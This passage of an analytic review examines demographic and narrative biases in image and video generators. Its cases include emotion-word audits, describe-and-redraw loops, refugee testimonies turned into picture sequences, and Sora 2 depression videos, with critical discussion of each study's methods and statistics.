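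A smaller study with human labellers supports the result for gender better than the one for race. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared prompts about positive and negative emotions. The share of men rose from 51% to 72% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 35% to 50% in Flux-1. The share of White people rose slightly in Flux-1, from 85% to 90%, but fell from 60% to 45% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The shift towards White people may therefore depend on the generator.

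### Photographs described and redrawn

Real photographs give a different starting point. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, had one model describe a photograph and another draw a new picture from the description:

photograph → description → new picture

The describing model, LLaVA-NeXT, was instructed to focus on the person's emotion or activity, ignore other aspects of the image, and write no more than 50 to 60 words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew the scene without seeing the photograph. The main tests used one round per photograph, because further rounds changed little. The photographs came from RAF-DB, which has more than 15,000 faces labelled by emotion, and PHASE, which has everyday scenes labelled by emotion or activity.

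The people in the new pictures were usually younger. In PHASE, the share of happy people labelled young rose from 20% to 65%. For emotions, the new pictures also showed more women:

| Photographs | Women in the originals | Women in the new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, happiness | 59% | 92% |
| RAF-DB, anger | 34% | 84% |
| PHASE, happiness | 50% | 77% |
| PHASE, anger | 14% | 57% |

The results varied more across activities. The share of women rose from 23% to 66% for dance and music but only from 9% to 20% for sports, and several other activities showed no reliable change in gender.

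Dogan and colleagues measured the size of these changes with a weighted Jaccard score, J, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no overlap. It converts directly to TVD:

TVD = (1 − J) / (1 + J)

On that scale, the changes for five labels were:

| Label | RAF-DB, gender | RAF-DB, age | PHASE, gender | PHASE, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
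| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Fear | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The researchers connect the rise in the share of women to the stereotype that women are more emotional. The row for neutral faces makes this explanation doubtful, because the share of women rose there too, and in both collections it rose more than for sad or happy faces. Much of the change may therefore come from the generator's general tendency to depict young women rather than from any link between women and emotion.

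The new pictures also lost much of the ethnic variety in RAF-DB. Asian people made up 18.1% of the sad faces in the photographs and 0.4% in the new pictures. Their share of the happy faces fell from 16.4% to 0.7%.

### Where the new faces came from

The descriptions mostly called the subject a "person" or "they", even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman, and they rarely mentioned age or ethnicity. In this setting, the generator supplied the demographics, whereas OpenAI's rewriter for DALL·E 3 often specified them.

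Cohen's kappa measures how well the labels for each photograph agree with those for its redrawn version, which indicates how much information the description lost. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the gender of angry people in RAF-DB, kappa was 0.04, so the gender in the photograph barely predicted the gender in the new picture. The instruction to ignore other aspects of the image probably contributed, and a describer without it might include more detail about the person.

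Part of the apparent drift could also come from the labelling, because the photographs' labels came with the two collections, while LLaVA labelled the new pictures. If LLaVA tends to label people as younger than human annotators do, the people in the new pictures would seem younger even if their ages had not changed. Labelling the original photographs with LLaVA as well would show how large this effect is.

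The redrawn images did not always preserve the emotion either. When Dogan and colleagues asked LLaVA to choose an emotion from a list, it recognised happiness in 84% of the happy RAF-DB photographs but only 53% of the redrawn versions. In PHASE, recognition fell only from 82% to 80%.

The researchers also mapped which parts of each picture influenced LLaVA's choice of emotion. Hair and background mattered about as much as the face, and the researchers suggest that attention to hair may help explain the drift. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because LLaVA's descriptions rarely indicated the person's gender.

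### Why the two studies disagree about gender

The results for anger look contradictory. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, the word "angry" cut the share of women from 42% to 5%. When Dogan and colleagues redrew angry faces from RAF-DB, the share of women rose from 34% to 84%.

The two studies' results differ partly because they use different baselines. Wei and colleagues compare emotional prompts with a neutral prompt, while Dogan and colleagues compare generated pictures with real photographs. This difference may be enough to reconcile their findings on age. With the neutral prompt, 92% of the faces in the audit were under 40. A generator that produces mostly young faces will make a varied set of real people look younger, even if an emotion word raises the ages somewhat above its usual output.

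The neutral photographs suggest that something similar could be true of gender. If about half of the neutral people in RAF-DB were women, as in the whole collection, then about 90% of the redrawn neutral people were women. The share among the redrawn angry people, 84%, would be slightly lower. Anger may therefore have pushed the pictures towards men in both studies, relative to the generator's default.

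The baselines still can't explain why one study ended with 5% women and the other with 84%. One possible reason is that the studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The audit used Medium, which drew women in only 17% of its neutral faces, while the other study used Large, which may have a different default.

The prompts also differed. Wei and colleagues asked for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait, whereas LLaVA's descriptions contained several sentences about expression and behaviour. Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the different results, because Dogan and colleagues also tried short prompts such as "a person feeling happy" and again got mostly women. However, that test had only five rounds per emotion, and some of the sad figures were silhouettes with no clear gender. Peinl's prompt about an emotional person also produced mostly women, so "emotional" and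 "sad" may shift the gender of generated figures in opposite directions. A researcher could separate these causes by giving both kinds of prompt to the same generator and labelling all the pictures with the same software.

The studies agree more closely on ethnicity. Happiness raised the share of Black faces from 8.0% to 19.2% in the audit and from 8.2% to 19.7% in the redrawn RAF-DB pictures. Anger also raised it in both, by smaller amounts, and Asian faces became rarer for both emotions. These similarities make it safer to generalise about a preference for young, non-Asian faces than about which gender a generator links with sadness.

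### From the person to the emotion

A model can also infer an emotion from who someone is. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) gave four open multimodal models 2,100 short survey responses about emotional events, such as "When an earlier friend was spreading negative rumours about me." The models had to name the main emotion a particular person would feel in each situation. The prompt identified the person with a label such as "an Asian Female", a photograph showing a neutral expression, or both.

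The models chose different emotions for different groups, even when the events were the same. With labels alone, they chose anger about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people, although each group had the same number of prompts. They chose shame most often for Asian people, and guilt more often for White people than for Latin people. They also tended to choose fear and sadness more often for women, and anger and frustration more often for men, although the pattern for sadness did not hold for Black people.

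The racial differences were smaller when the models were given only a photograph. They could still identify the person's race correctly in 77% of the photographs, which suggests that they recognised it but relied on it less. A written label seems to lead to stronger stereotyping than a face does.

This matters for the previous section's idea of storing a diary writer's appearance and reusing it. If "Black man" appears next to the diary entry, the model may be more likely to interpret hurt as anger. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model interpret the entry first, then giving it the writer's appearance only when it needs to describe the person to draw.

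These results do not show whom a generator would draw for each emotion. The two questions are related by Bayes' rule:

P(group | emotion) = P(emotion | group) × P(group) / P(emotion)

Here P(group) is how often the model shows that group in general. A model could associate anger with Black people and still draw mostly White faces for anger, if it draws White people by default. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, anger raised the share of Black faces to 13%, but 63% of the angry faces were White.

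Language models and image generators may have opposite gender biases for sadness. The language models studied by Kamruzzaman and colleagues linked sadness more with women, while the generators in the audit drew more men. In a system with a separate rewriter, a sad diary entry could therefore produce an image of a woman if the rewriter specifies a gender, but a man if it writes only "a person".

### Longer prompts and their settings

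Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, tested text closer to a diary entry, which contains places, events and other people as well as emotions. He had GPT-4o write 80 scenes of three to five sentences about pastors, judges, poets and rappers, without names or demographic details. Half the scenes had a neutral tone overall and half were slightly negative. GPT-4o then turned each scene into a prompt for DALL·E 3.

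The longer text did not make the people more varied. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were White men, and 16 of the 20 poets were men. Women and people who were not White appeared more often in the background. Most of the adults looked 20 to 45 years old, which is young for judges.

The negative tone made little difference. The number of rappers who were not White rose from two to five out of ten, but with so few pictures this could easily be chance. Setting seemed to matter more. The only poet who was not White appeared in a scene at a "cultural festival", while poets in cafes, lecture halls and radio studios were all White. Ferreira argues that the model shows some groups mainly in situations that people associate with them. One poet is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible and easy to test by moving the same story to different places.

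Ferreira suggests that the longer prompts bypassed OpenAI's measures for diversifying the people shown. Another possible reason is that he asked for ten pictures at a time in a single conversation, and he noticed that repeating a task in one conversation made such problems worse. If earlier pictures influenced later ones, 20 White judges are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from 20 separate requests. He also coded all the pictures himself, and both models have since changed or been replaced.

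His example of a poet at a university shows that the rewriting could change the feeling too. In the original scene, a professor challenges the poet, who copes well but "couldn't shake off the criticism". GPT-4o's prompt leaves out the professor and the lasting hurt, and makes the lecture about poetry and social change. Someone checking only the poet's gender and ethnicity would miss these changes.

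### From one word to a diary entry

The direction of the gender shift is the least safe result to apply to personal writing, because it differed between studies and a narrative gives the model many other cues. For example, "I could not get out of bed after she left" contains no emotion word, but the rewriter might add "lonely" or "sad", and the generator would then respond to a word the writer never used. The rewriter might also add "a young woman", which would largely determine the gender and age shown before the emotion could affect them. A skewed system prompt could have a similar effect.

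The emotions in a diary entry are also less clear-cut. The passage moves from loss and exhaustion to answering a brother's call, which could bring relief or just end the ringing. Wei and colleagues tested six basic emotions, which do not include grief, shame or relief. They did not test any of the commercial systems that most diary writers would use. Their prompts also asked for a face looking at the camera, but a picture of the diary scene might show a small figure under a blanket.

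The bias toward young faces is more likely to carry over, because it appears with neutral prompts, single emotion words, redrawn photographs and Ferreira's longer scenes. Some ethnic groups are also repeatedly underrepresented, although which ones depends on the generator and the setting.

A simple calculation shows what the audit's result for sadness would mean if it did apply. Suppose that 70% of the people who use a diary app to write about sad experiences are women, and that the generator chooses their gender as the eight generators did on average, with 26% women. By the formula in the previous section, the picture would match the writer's gender only about 40% of the time:

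0.26 × 0.70 + 0.74 × 0.30 ≈ 0.40

Choosing at random would do better. A researcher could test what happens with real entries by running the same account many times, with and without an added emotion word, in several settings.

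## Refugee oral histories turned into picture sequences

Besides emotion, a spoken account of leaving a country contains a sequence of events, places, other people, and details that only the speaker would remember. *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) turned 82 such interviews into six-picture sequences and scored what the pictures preserved. Because the input was real personal testimony, the study is more relevant to diary writers than most tests of image generators.

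The interviews come from the *Oral History Archive* of Princeton's Religion and Forced Migration Initiative, which holds 163 conversations with refugees and asylees in the United States whose religious lives mattered to their journeys. Each interview lasts about an hour, and the researchers report using a key three-minute segment of each, although the two excerpts they print are nine and twenty minutes long.

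### Two routes from testimony to pictures

To turn a testimony into a sequence of pictures, a model has to decide where one moment ends and the next begins. The researchers compared two ways of doing this. In the summary pipeline, GPT-5 mini wrote a continuous third-person summary of the testimony. In the scene pipeline, the same model extracted evidence such as dates and objects, added background on the period and region, split the testimony into episodes, and wrote a scene for each. A last step checked the scenes against the transcript.

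transcript → summary → six visual descriptions → six pictures

transcript → evidence and background → episodes → scenes → fact check → six visual descriptions → six pictures

The summary had to be about as long as the scene text, so neither pipeline could score better just because its text was longer. Both pipelines also used the same instructions for writing the visual descriptions and the same image generator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

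### Three kinds of loss

The researchers drew on oral-history theory to define three ways in which a sequence can fail.

- **Dissolved transitions.** The historian Alessandro Portelli argued that the way a speaker arranges events and moves between them is itself evidence. A smooth summary can merge separate memories and hide the jumps.
- **Generic detail.** Marianne Hirsch, who studies how families pass on memories, found that they do so through particular objects, recurring questions and unfinished sentences. An image generator may replace these with stock refugee imagery, such as isolated figures, borders and dark rooms.
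- **Damage to facts or identity.** The pictures may change the course of events, the place or period, or who the speaker is.

In the invented diary passage, merging the brother's two phone calls would remove the transition between them. Drawing a dark cloud instead of the stone would replace a specific detail with a generic one, and turning the brother into a husband would introduce a factual error.

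Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the results from 1 to 5 on 15 measures, seven for the texts and eight for the pictures. It scored each item ten times. These were the averages for the summaries and scene texts:

| Measure | Type of loss | Summary | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear transitions between episodes | transitions | 1.69 | 4.91 |
| Scenes that could be drawn | transitions | 2.62 | 4.82 |
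| Overall course of events | facts or identity | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Speaker's identity and context | facts or identity | 4.18 | 3.06 |
| Grounding in the testimony | facts or identity | 4.03 | 3.41 |
| Dates, places, names and relationships | facts or identity | 3.98 | 3.53 |
| Invention within acceptable limits | separate check | 3.88 | 3.95 |

The scene pipeline's lead on the first two measures is unsurprising, because its text came divided into numbered scenes, while the instructions for the summary ruled out any scene plan. Its losses on the other measures are more informative, because both pipelines had instructions to preserve chronology and the main facts. The scene pipeline also had a fact checker and a warning not to split a tight chain of causes, but it scored more than a point lower on the course of events and on identity.

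### Why the pictures scored almost the same

The large differences between the texts nearly vanished in the pictures:

| Measure | Type of loss | Summary | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression from panel to panel | transitions | 3.87 | 4.04 |
| Shift from the interview to the past | transitions | 3.97 | 4.18 |
| Action rather than posing | transitions | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Avoidance of refugee clichés | generic detail | 3.45 | 3.78 |
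| Detail specific to the testimony | generic detail | 3.90 | 3.97 |
| Range of evidence shown | generic detail | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Consistent identity | facts or identity | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Plausible period and region | facts or identity | 4.07 | 4.05 |

The scene pipeline led by 3.22 points on clear transitions in the text, but no gap between the pictures exceeded 0.33. Many of these gaps could be due to chance. If the two pipelines' scores varied independently, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 across 66 interviews, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.16:

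0.9 × √(2/66) ≈ 0.16

Comparing the pipelines on the same interviews may make the estimates more precise, but a gap of 0.07 is still weak evidence, and scoring each item ten times doesn't increase the number of interviews.

The researchers conclude that the image generator is a bottleneck that fails to carry improvements in the text through to the pictures. Their design can't show this, because a language model first turned each text into six visual descriptions, which the generator then drew. The language model had to find six distinct scenes in either text, so even a summary with no scene breaks was divided into scenes at this step. The difference between the texts may therefore have disappeared before the generator drew anything. Scoring the visual descriptions as well would show whether it did.

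The instructions for both sets of pictures warned against "generic stock refugee imagery", so the cliché scores don't show how often the generator would use such imagery without a warning. The researchers did not score the texts for it.

### Interviews without a complete sequence

The researchers planned 984 pictures, six from each pipeline for each of the 82 interviews. Safety filters blocked some and left 16 interviews with incomplete sequences, so the picture scores cover 66 interviews and 792 pictures. The text scores cover all 82 interviews.

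If the filters mostly blocked accounts of violence, the picture scores mainly cover the milder stories. Some violent material did get through, since the paper includes pictures for a family threatened with kidnapping by a cartel. But losing a fifth of the interviews is a serious problem for an archive that wants to illustrate all its speakers, because leaving a speaker out does more harm than including a picture with a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that safety filters can conflict with preserving the cultural record.

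### Problems with the model judge

No people rated the texts or the pictures. A Gemini model judged pictures made by another Gemini model, and the two may have similar biases about what a refugee's life looks like. Both pipelines used the same generator, so a preference for Gemini's pictures would not obviously favour either pipeline, but it could raise both sets of scores or cause the judge to miss clichés that the models share. The text scores don't have this problem because an OpenAI model wrote the texts.

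The judge also saw which pipeline had made each picture, and the summary pipeline's picture always came first. Some model judges favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers should have hidden the labels and varied the order. The summary pipeline could use up to 22,000 characters of transcript, but the text judge received a version cut to 12,000 characters and the picture judge one cut to 7,000. If the shortened transcript left out a true detail, a judge could easily mistake it for an invention.

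Two of the picture measures have a more basic problem. Under the published instructions, the judge sees one picture from each pipeline at a time, both from the same position in the sequence. A single picture can't show whether the speaker looks the same in the next one or whether the story progresses. The summary pipeline won 87% of comparisons on consistent identity, but the judge must have based those decisions partly on the accompanying text.

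### A conflict partly built into the measure

For each interview, the researchers compared the scene pipeline's text with the summary on the two measures of scene planning and the four measures of how well facts and identity were preserved. The scene pipeline did better on planning but worse on preservation in 59 interviews, which the researchers counted as conflicts. It did better on both in 24 interviews, and the summary did better on both in 2.

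These numbers add up to 85, but there were only 82 interviews, and the published percentages imply a total of 86. The error probably doesn't change the main result. Even if all three extra cases came from the 59 conflicts, 56 of the 82 interviews (68%) would still show a conflict.

The explanation for the conflict is less secure. The researchers say that the best predictor is the strength of the testimony's narrative structure, and that splitting a well-structured story damages it. But they measured structure only indirectly, using the summary's score for preserving the overall course of events, which is also part of the outcome.

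Suppose s is the summary's score on this measure and m is the scene text's score. The change in preservation is m − s, so a high s makes a loss more likely even if the testimony has no influence. If s and m were unrelated, their published standard deviations would still produce a strong negative correlation between the predictor and the change:

corr(s, m − s) = −σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₘ²) = −0.85 / √(0.85² + 1.21²) ≈ −0.57

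The other three preservation measures would dilute this effect, because they don't contain s. But the same judge scored all of them in one call, so a good overall impression of a summary could raise them together. Scores also stop at 5, so no scene text can beat a summary that scores 5. The researchers' explanation may still be right, but testing it requires a separate measure, such as ratings of the transcripts by oral historians before either pipeline runs.

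The same problem affects their advice on which pipeline to use. They recommend running the summary first and switching to the scene pipeline if the summary scores below about 3.0 on the course of events. They based that threshold on the same 82 interviews. A low score could mean that the testimony is loosely structured, or just that the model summarised a well-structured story badly.

### What happened to two testimonies

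The paper prints two testimonies with the texts and visual descriptions made from them. Captions in the main text seem to swap the two speakers, cases 38 and 80, so the pictures beside them are unreliable evidence. The longer appendix matches each speaker to a transcript, so readers can follow individual details through the steps.

In case 80, a young Cuban man describes his family's journey through Mexico. At the airport, an immigration officer takes them into a small room and demands money. Their taxi driver then warns that a cartel will stop them and demand a ransom. They escape into a shop. Vans gather outside, and armed federal agents eventually rescue them. That night the agents take the family to a karaoke bar.

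The summary pipeline's visual descriptions keep most of this sequence, including the bribe, the warning, the rescue and the karaoke. But the family had invented a story about a relative who was coming to buy them a car, and the summary presents part of it as fact. In the summary, an agent promises safe passage to "the sister", when he had promised to help the family reach the border.

The scene pipeline's visual descriptions omit the taxi driver's warning, the vans and the rescue. The mother calls for help and the family hurries towards the shops with no visible reason. The passport check comes after this scene instead of before it, and the officer who demanded a bribe now holds out his palms "in reassurance". A cousin's visa delay, a minor part of the account, appears in two of the six panels.

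Another error comes from the ambiguous word "restrained". The scene text has the speaker sitting "restrained, voice low", which presumably means that he is calm, but the visual description makes him a middle-aged man "slightly restrained at the wrists". A man who agreed to an interview could therefore look like a prisoner. The description of the last panel makes him a young student, so his age is already inconsistent before the generator draws anyone.

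In case 38, the visual descriptions from both pipelines wrongly make the speaker, Darara Gubo, a woman. He explains his decision to run for the city council in Clarkston, Georgia. USA for UNHCR's *At Refuge Coffee Co. in Clarkston, Georgia, the mission is much bigger* (2023) refers to him as a man and profiles him as an attorney from Ethiopia. The summary introduces "her" and also moves part of the story to Miami. The printed scene text calls him only "the speaker", so in that pipeline the change seems to have happened when the model wrote the visual descriptions.

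The researchers report that the scene pipeline scored best on every text measure in this case. That may be fair, because its text had not yet changed the speaker's gender or moved him to Miami, but a good text score did not prevent an error in the next step. The excerpt doesn't state his gender, though the archive lists it for its speakers.

Another error probably began with the speech recognition. Gubo almost certainly said that "Clarkston" has many nonprofits, but the transcript has "the collection" instead. The scene text turns this into a service named "Time for the Collection", and the visual description puts that title on a pamphlet. The mistake then looks like a specific, realistic detail, so it might even improve the picture's score on a check for generic pictures.

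Both sets of visual descriptions also omit a true detail from Gubo's account, that he once lived in his car. This helps explain why he wants to help people who are struggling. The summary refers only to "past experiences of poverty and instability", so the viewer sees a hopeful candidate with flyers but not the experience behind his campaign.

### One hundred rounds of describing and redrawing

Gubo's car was lost in one pass from testimony to pictures. Other researchers repeat the conversion many times to see which details last. In the journal *Patterns*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two openly available models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt:

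text → picture → description → picture → description → …

The researchers started with 100 varied sentences written by a language model, none of them a personal account. They ran each sentence through 100 cycles at each of seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, for 700 runs in total. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups that the researchers call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, night-time cities, gothic cathedrals, grand interiors and villages.

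The starting sentences had little lasting influence. On a scale of distance between texts, the final descriptions were 0.85 to 0.87 from the sentences that started their runs, almost as far as the varied starting sentences were from each other (about 0.90). Higher temperatures produced more variation between steps but led to the same kinds of scene.

The number 12 is approximate. The researchers used k-means, a method that sorts items into however many groups one requests, and chose 12 because adding more groups helped little beyond that point. When they analysed each temperature separately, they got between 14 and 20 groups. The 12 groups differ in subject, with one covering sports and action and another covering domestic scenes and food. The researchers grouped the final descriptions, not the pictures.

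A second experiment suggests that the describing model matters more than the image generator. Hintze and colleagues ran 40 starting sentences through every pairing of four describing models and four generators. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per step, and the choice of generator for 0.2%, so most of the variation came from neither. Because they measured changes in the descriptions, a model's writing style could also have affected the result.

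### The eight-page book

A model wrote one opening sentence that reads like a diary entry. In it, a narrator sitting "particularly alone, surrounded by nature" finds an old book "with exactly eight pages" that tells a story in a forgotten language and is waiting for a reader. The paper does not show the loop's output for this sentence, but we can work out which details one cycle might lose.

| Detail | In a picture | In a short description of the picture |
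|---|---|---|
| The narrator, "I" | some visible person, or nobody | "a figure", perhaps with a gender |
| Being alone | nobody else in view | probably kept |
| Nature | easy to show | probably kept, perhaps with added light |
| An old book | easy to show | probably kept |
| Exactly eight pages | very hard to show | "an old book" |
| The forgotten language | strange marks at most | perhaps "mysterious writing" |
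| Finding the book | looks much like reading it | "reads an old book" |
| The story waiting for a reader | has no visible form | lost |

The first cycle might therefore produce "A solitary figure reads an ancient book in a sunlit forest." This invented sentence keeps the setting and the main object but loses the discovery, the page count and the unread story. The next picture can't restore them, because the generator receives only the new sentence. If a later description mentions the forest but not the reader, the picture could become an ordinary landscape.

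The paper gives the example of a sentence about a prime minister trying to win support for a fragile peace deal as military action approaches. The first picture showed what might be a politician with a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room. The pictures could convey the politics only through visible clues, such as papers on a desk, and LLaVA had no means of identifying which papers mattered.

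Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, found similar losses when they tested seven systems in loops. In their examples, four clocks became a crowd of clocks, a baseball bat became a spoon, a brown bus turned yellow, and a city appeared around an empty road. A picture can easily show some of the details that were lost.

### What a loop shows about one conversion

In *Visual elevator music*, a commentary on the experiment, Elgammal (2026) calls the loop a diagnostic tool because it shows what the models preserve when nobody intervenes. This use is reasonable, since a system's tendency to drop the people from a scene but keep the architecture may be too weak to notice in one picture. Elgammal also argues that cultural stagnation is already happening, but an experiment without human users or an audience can't establish that.

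Repetition also exaggerates small losses. Suppose that a detail has a probability r of surviving each cycle and never returns once lost. Its chance of surviving n cycles is

P = rⁿ

If r is 0.95, the detail has a 95% chance of surviving one cycle but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. A system that is fairly faithful in ordinary use could lose nearly everything in the loop.

Shorter loops give a better idea of r. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, ran five-round loops with GPT-4o and DALL·E 3. Even when the prompt contained a single common concept, the concept had disappeared or changed after five rounds in 26.4% of cases. If the rate of loss was constant, the chance of surviving one round was about 94%:

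r = (1 − 0.264)^(1/5) ≈ 0.94

A personal account contains many details. Even if ten of them each had a 94% chance of surviving one round, independently of the others, all ten would survive only about 54% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tested 400 pairs of concepts, such as a cow and a cola drink, in three five-round loops each. In 246 of the pairs, the two concepts stopped appearing together at some point. The researchers made the pairs by combining 150 common concepts, not by drawing on real requests. They also checked the written descriptions rather than the pictures, so some concepts may have remained in the pictures.

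Unlike these loops, an ordinary request usually involves no description of a finished picture, and the system can keep the writer's original text, which a loop discards after the first picture. Hintze and colleagues also limited LLaVA to 50 words and told it to write in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged dramatic scenery. Their models are old, and some systems drift faster than others. In tests by Mollah and colleagues, the model BAGEL kept the meaning stable over many cycles, while VILA-U drifted quickly.

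The loop experiment may also miss the loss that matters most to a diary writer, which occurs between the text and the first picture. Hintze and colleagues excluded that picture from their analysis because the elaborate opening sentences were hard to reconstruct from an image, but it is the only one most users would ever see. The rest of the run shows where the models drift after much of the original account may already be lost.

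A single cycle can still change a great deal. Dogan and colleagues designed a loop but stopped it after one cycle in their large runs, and the people in the redrawn photographs were usually younger than in the originals. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) ran one cycle with a preview version of the generator from the oral-history study. They made 150 pictures from prompts, had a Gemini model describe them, and generated new pictures from the descriptions. By their measures, 99.3% of the new pictures looked substantially different from the originals, and 91.5% had lost much of the originals' structure.

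The measures behind those figures compare appearance, layout and colour, which would also differ between two pictures made from the same prompt. The figures therefore don't mean that nearly all the pictures lost their meaning. A second picture of Gubo's story could score badly because it showed the car from another angle, even if it kept the detail that both pipelines left out.

People lose details in this kind of chain too. Hintze and colleagues compare their results with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people reproduced stories or pictures from memory and passed them on. The stories and pictures became simpler and closer to what each person already expected. Hintze and colleagues also cite studies which found that people who communicate through drawings keep more variety when they can respond to each other. A writer can respond by rejecting a picture and explaining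 what is missing.

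## Plots and endings that the text did not contain

Generators can omit events from an account, as both pipelines did when they left out the car Darara Gubo had lived in, but they can also add events. Something has to happen in ten seconds of video or four panels of a comic, so a generator may add a cause, a turning point or an ending that the text never mentioned. Researchers have seen this with single-word prompts and with short scenarios about two strangers, but they have not yet tested it on diaries.

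### A hundred videos of depression

For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), Flathers, Smith and colleagues gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 the single word "Depression" 100 times in November 2025. They made half of the videos in the Sora app, where people posted clips to a shared feed, and half through the API, which developers use to call the model from their own software. Because the prompt was only one word, the system had to supply the person, the setting and any plot.

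Of the 50 app videos, 39 moved from depression towards hope or relief, compared with 7 of the 50 API videos. One app video starts with a storm cloud inside a dark room. Debris labelled "fatigue" and "hopelessness" floats past, and a person turns towards a bright window after about six seconds and is outdoors in the sun, smiling, by the ninth. In a typical API video, someone in a grey hoodie sits on a bed and looks down for all 12 seconds.

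| | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with a recovery | 78% | 14% |
| Change in brightness per second (scale of 0 to 255) | +2.90 | −0.18 |
| Cuts per video | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Movement (pixels per frame) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| More common gender | male, 68% | female, 59% |
| First-person pronouns as a share of spoken words | 4% | 8% |

The two people who coded the videos knew which ones came from the app, so they may have been more inclined to see a recovery in those. They agreed well but not perfectly on the plots (kappa = 0.69). The app's videos got steadily lighter while the API's stayed dark, and this result doesn't depend on the coders' judgement because software measured the brightness.

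Apart from the plot, the two sets looked much alike. Someone was seated in 94% of the videos and looking down in 93%. Of the figures, 98% were alone and 88% looked 20 to 30 years old. The coders tagged hoodies 194 times, windows 148 times and rain 83 times, counting some objects more than once in a video. Videos that showed a recovery mostly reversed this imagery. In an earlier version of the paper, Flathers and colleagues counted beds in 32 recovery videos before the turning point and in 1 after it. The count for rain went from 23 to 1, and the count for sunlight or a sunrise went from 3 to 17.

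The age default fits the preference for young faces in the studies of emotion words. The gender default is less clear because it differed between the app and the API. The API's 59% could be chance variation around an even split, but chance does not easily explain the gap between the app and the API. A finding that a model "draws depressed people as men" may therefore be true of one product but not of another built on the same model.

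### Where the recoveries came from

Flathers and colleagues use a general diagram of video platforms to compare the app with the API. Requests through either pass through the same safety filters and reach the same base model. The app adds a layer before generation, which can process the prompt, set defaults for the clip and make changes for policy reasons, and another after generation, which controls what appears in the feed. The API skips both. If the diagram fits Sora, the gap of 64 percentage points between the app and the API on an identical prompt is strong evidence that the product layer is responsible.

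Nobody outside OpenAI could see what the app sent to the model, so outsiders have to infer the cause. The app might have had a system prompt that called for hope, or a rewriter that turned every request into a short script. The clips also differed in length, at 10 seconds in the app and 12 through the API. This can't easily explain the result, since the longer API clips showed fewer recoveries, but other default settings may have differed too.

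OpenAI's rules might explain the happy endings, but they wouldn't require them. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists "content glorifying depression" among the things OpenAI might remove from the feed, and a video of someone sitting sadly on a bed doesn't glorify depression. The rule also concerns sharing videos, not making them, and the page dates from after the experiment.

Filters alone are an unlikely explanation. Suppose that the app's model produced recoveries 14% of the time, like the API's, and that a filter removed only videos without one. If k is the share of those bleak videos that got through, then

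0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86k) = 0.78

k ≈ 0.05

The filter would have had to block about 95% of the bleak videos, which means rejecting roughly four out of every five requests, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. More likely, something changed the videos before or during generation.

That change may have had nothing to do with depression. The app's videos had about four scenes each, and the API's had fewer than two. If the app asked for several scenes whatever the subject, the model would need a change to fill them, and recovery is an obvious one. The study used only one word. Testing a word like "laundry" on both routes would have helped to settle this, because if the app's laundry videos also went from gloom to sunshine, a mental health policy would not be the reason. Nobody can run that comparison now, because the app closed in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know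 about the Sora discontinuation*. The API was due to follow in September.

Seven of the API's videos also showed recoveries, so the app probably strengthened a tendency the model already had. Flathers and colleagues connect this tendency to the sociologist Arthur Frank's "restitution narrative", a popular kind of illness story in which sickness is an interruption and health returns at the end. A model trained on many such stories could reproduce the plot without any instruction to be hopeful.

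### Stock pictures of depression

AI tools were producing the seated figure before Sora 2 was released. Saladie, Llorente and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, collected 30 pictures that four tools had made in June 2023 from the prompt "depression". In 18 of them, a person sat looking down with their hands to their head or their arms around their knees. The researchers compared these with 30 pictures from Spanish newspapers, which were more varied, partly because 11 showed celebrities.

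They then surveyed 390 people with depression and 402 young people without a diagnosis, using 15 pictures from each source. Respondents chose the pictures they found most appropriate, realistic or inclusive, and those they found most stereotyped or harmful. Half of the survey revealed which pictures came from AI.

People with depression chose AI pictures much less often when they knew the source. AI pictures made up 56% of their choices on the favourable questions and 62% on the unfavourable ones when the source was hidden, but only 35% and 44% when it was shown. The paper concludes that people find AI pictures more stigmatising, but these figures suggest a more mixed reaction. Without labels, people chose the AI pictures more often as both good and bad depictions, perhaps because they were the most recognisable pictures of depression in the set.

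On the favourable questions, people with depression most often chose a picture of a woman sitting with her face hidden in her arms, whether or not they knew the sources. A stock picture can therefore feel true to someone who has the illness. It becomes a problem when it replaces something more specific that the person wrote, as stock refugee imagery can replace the details of a testimony. These pictures come from generators more than three years old, so they are better evidence of where the convention came from than of how current systems behave.

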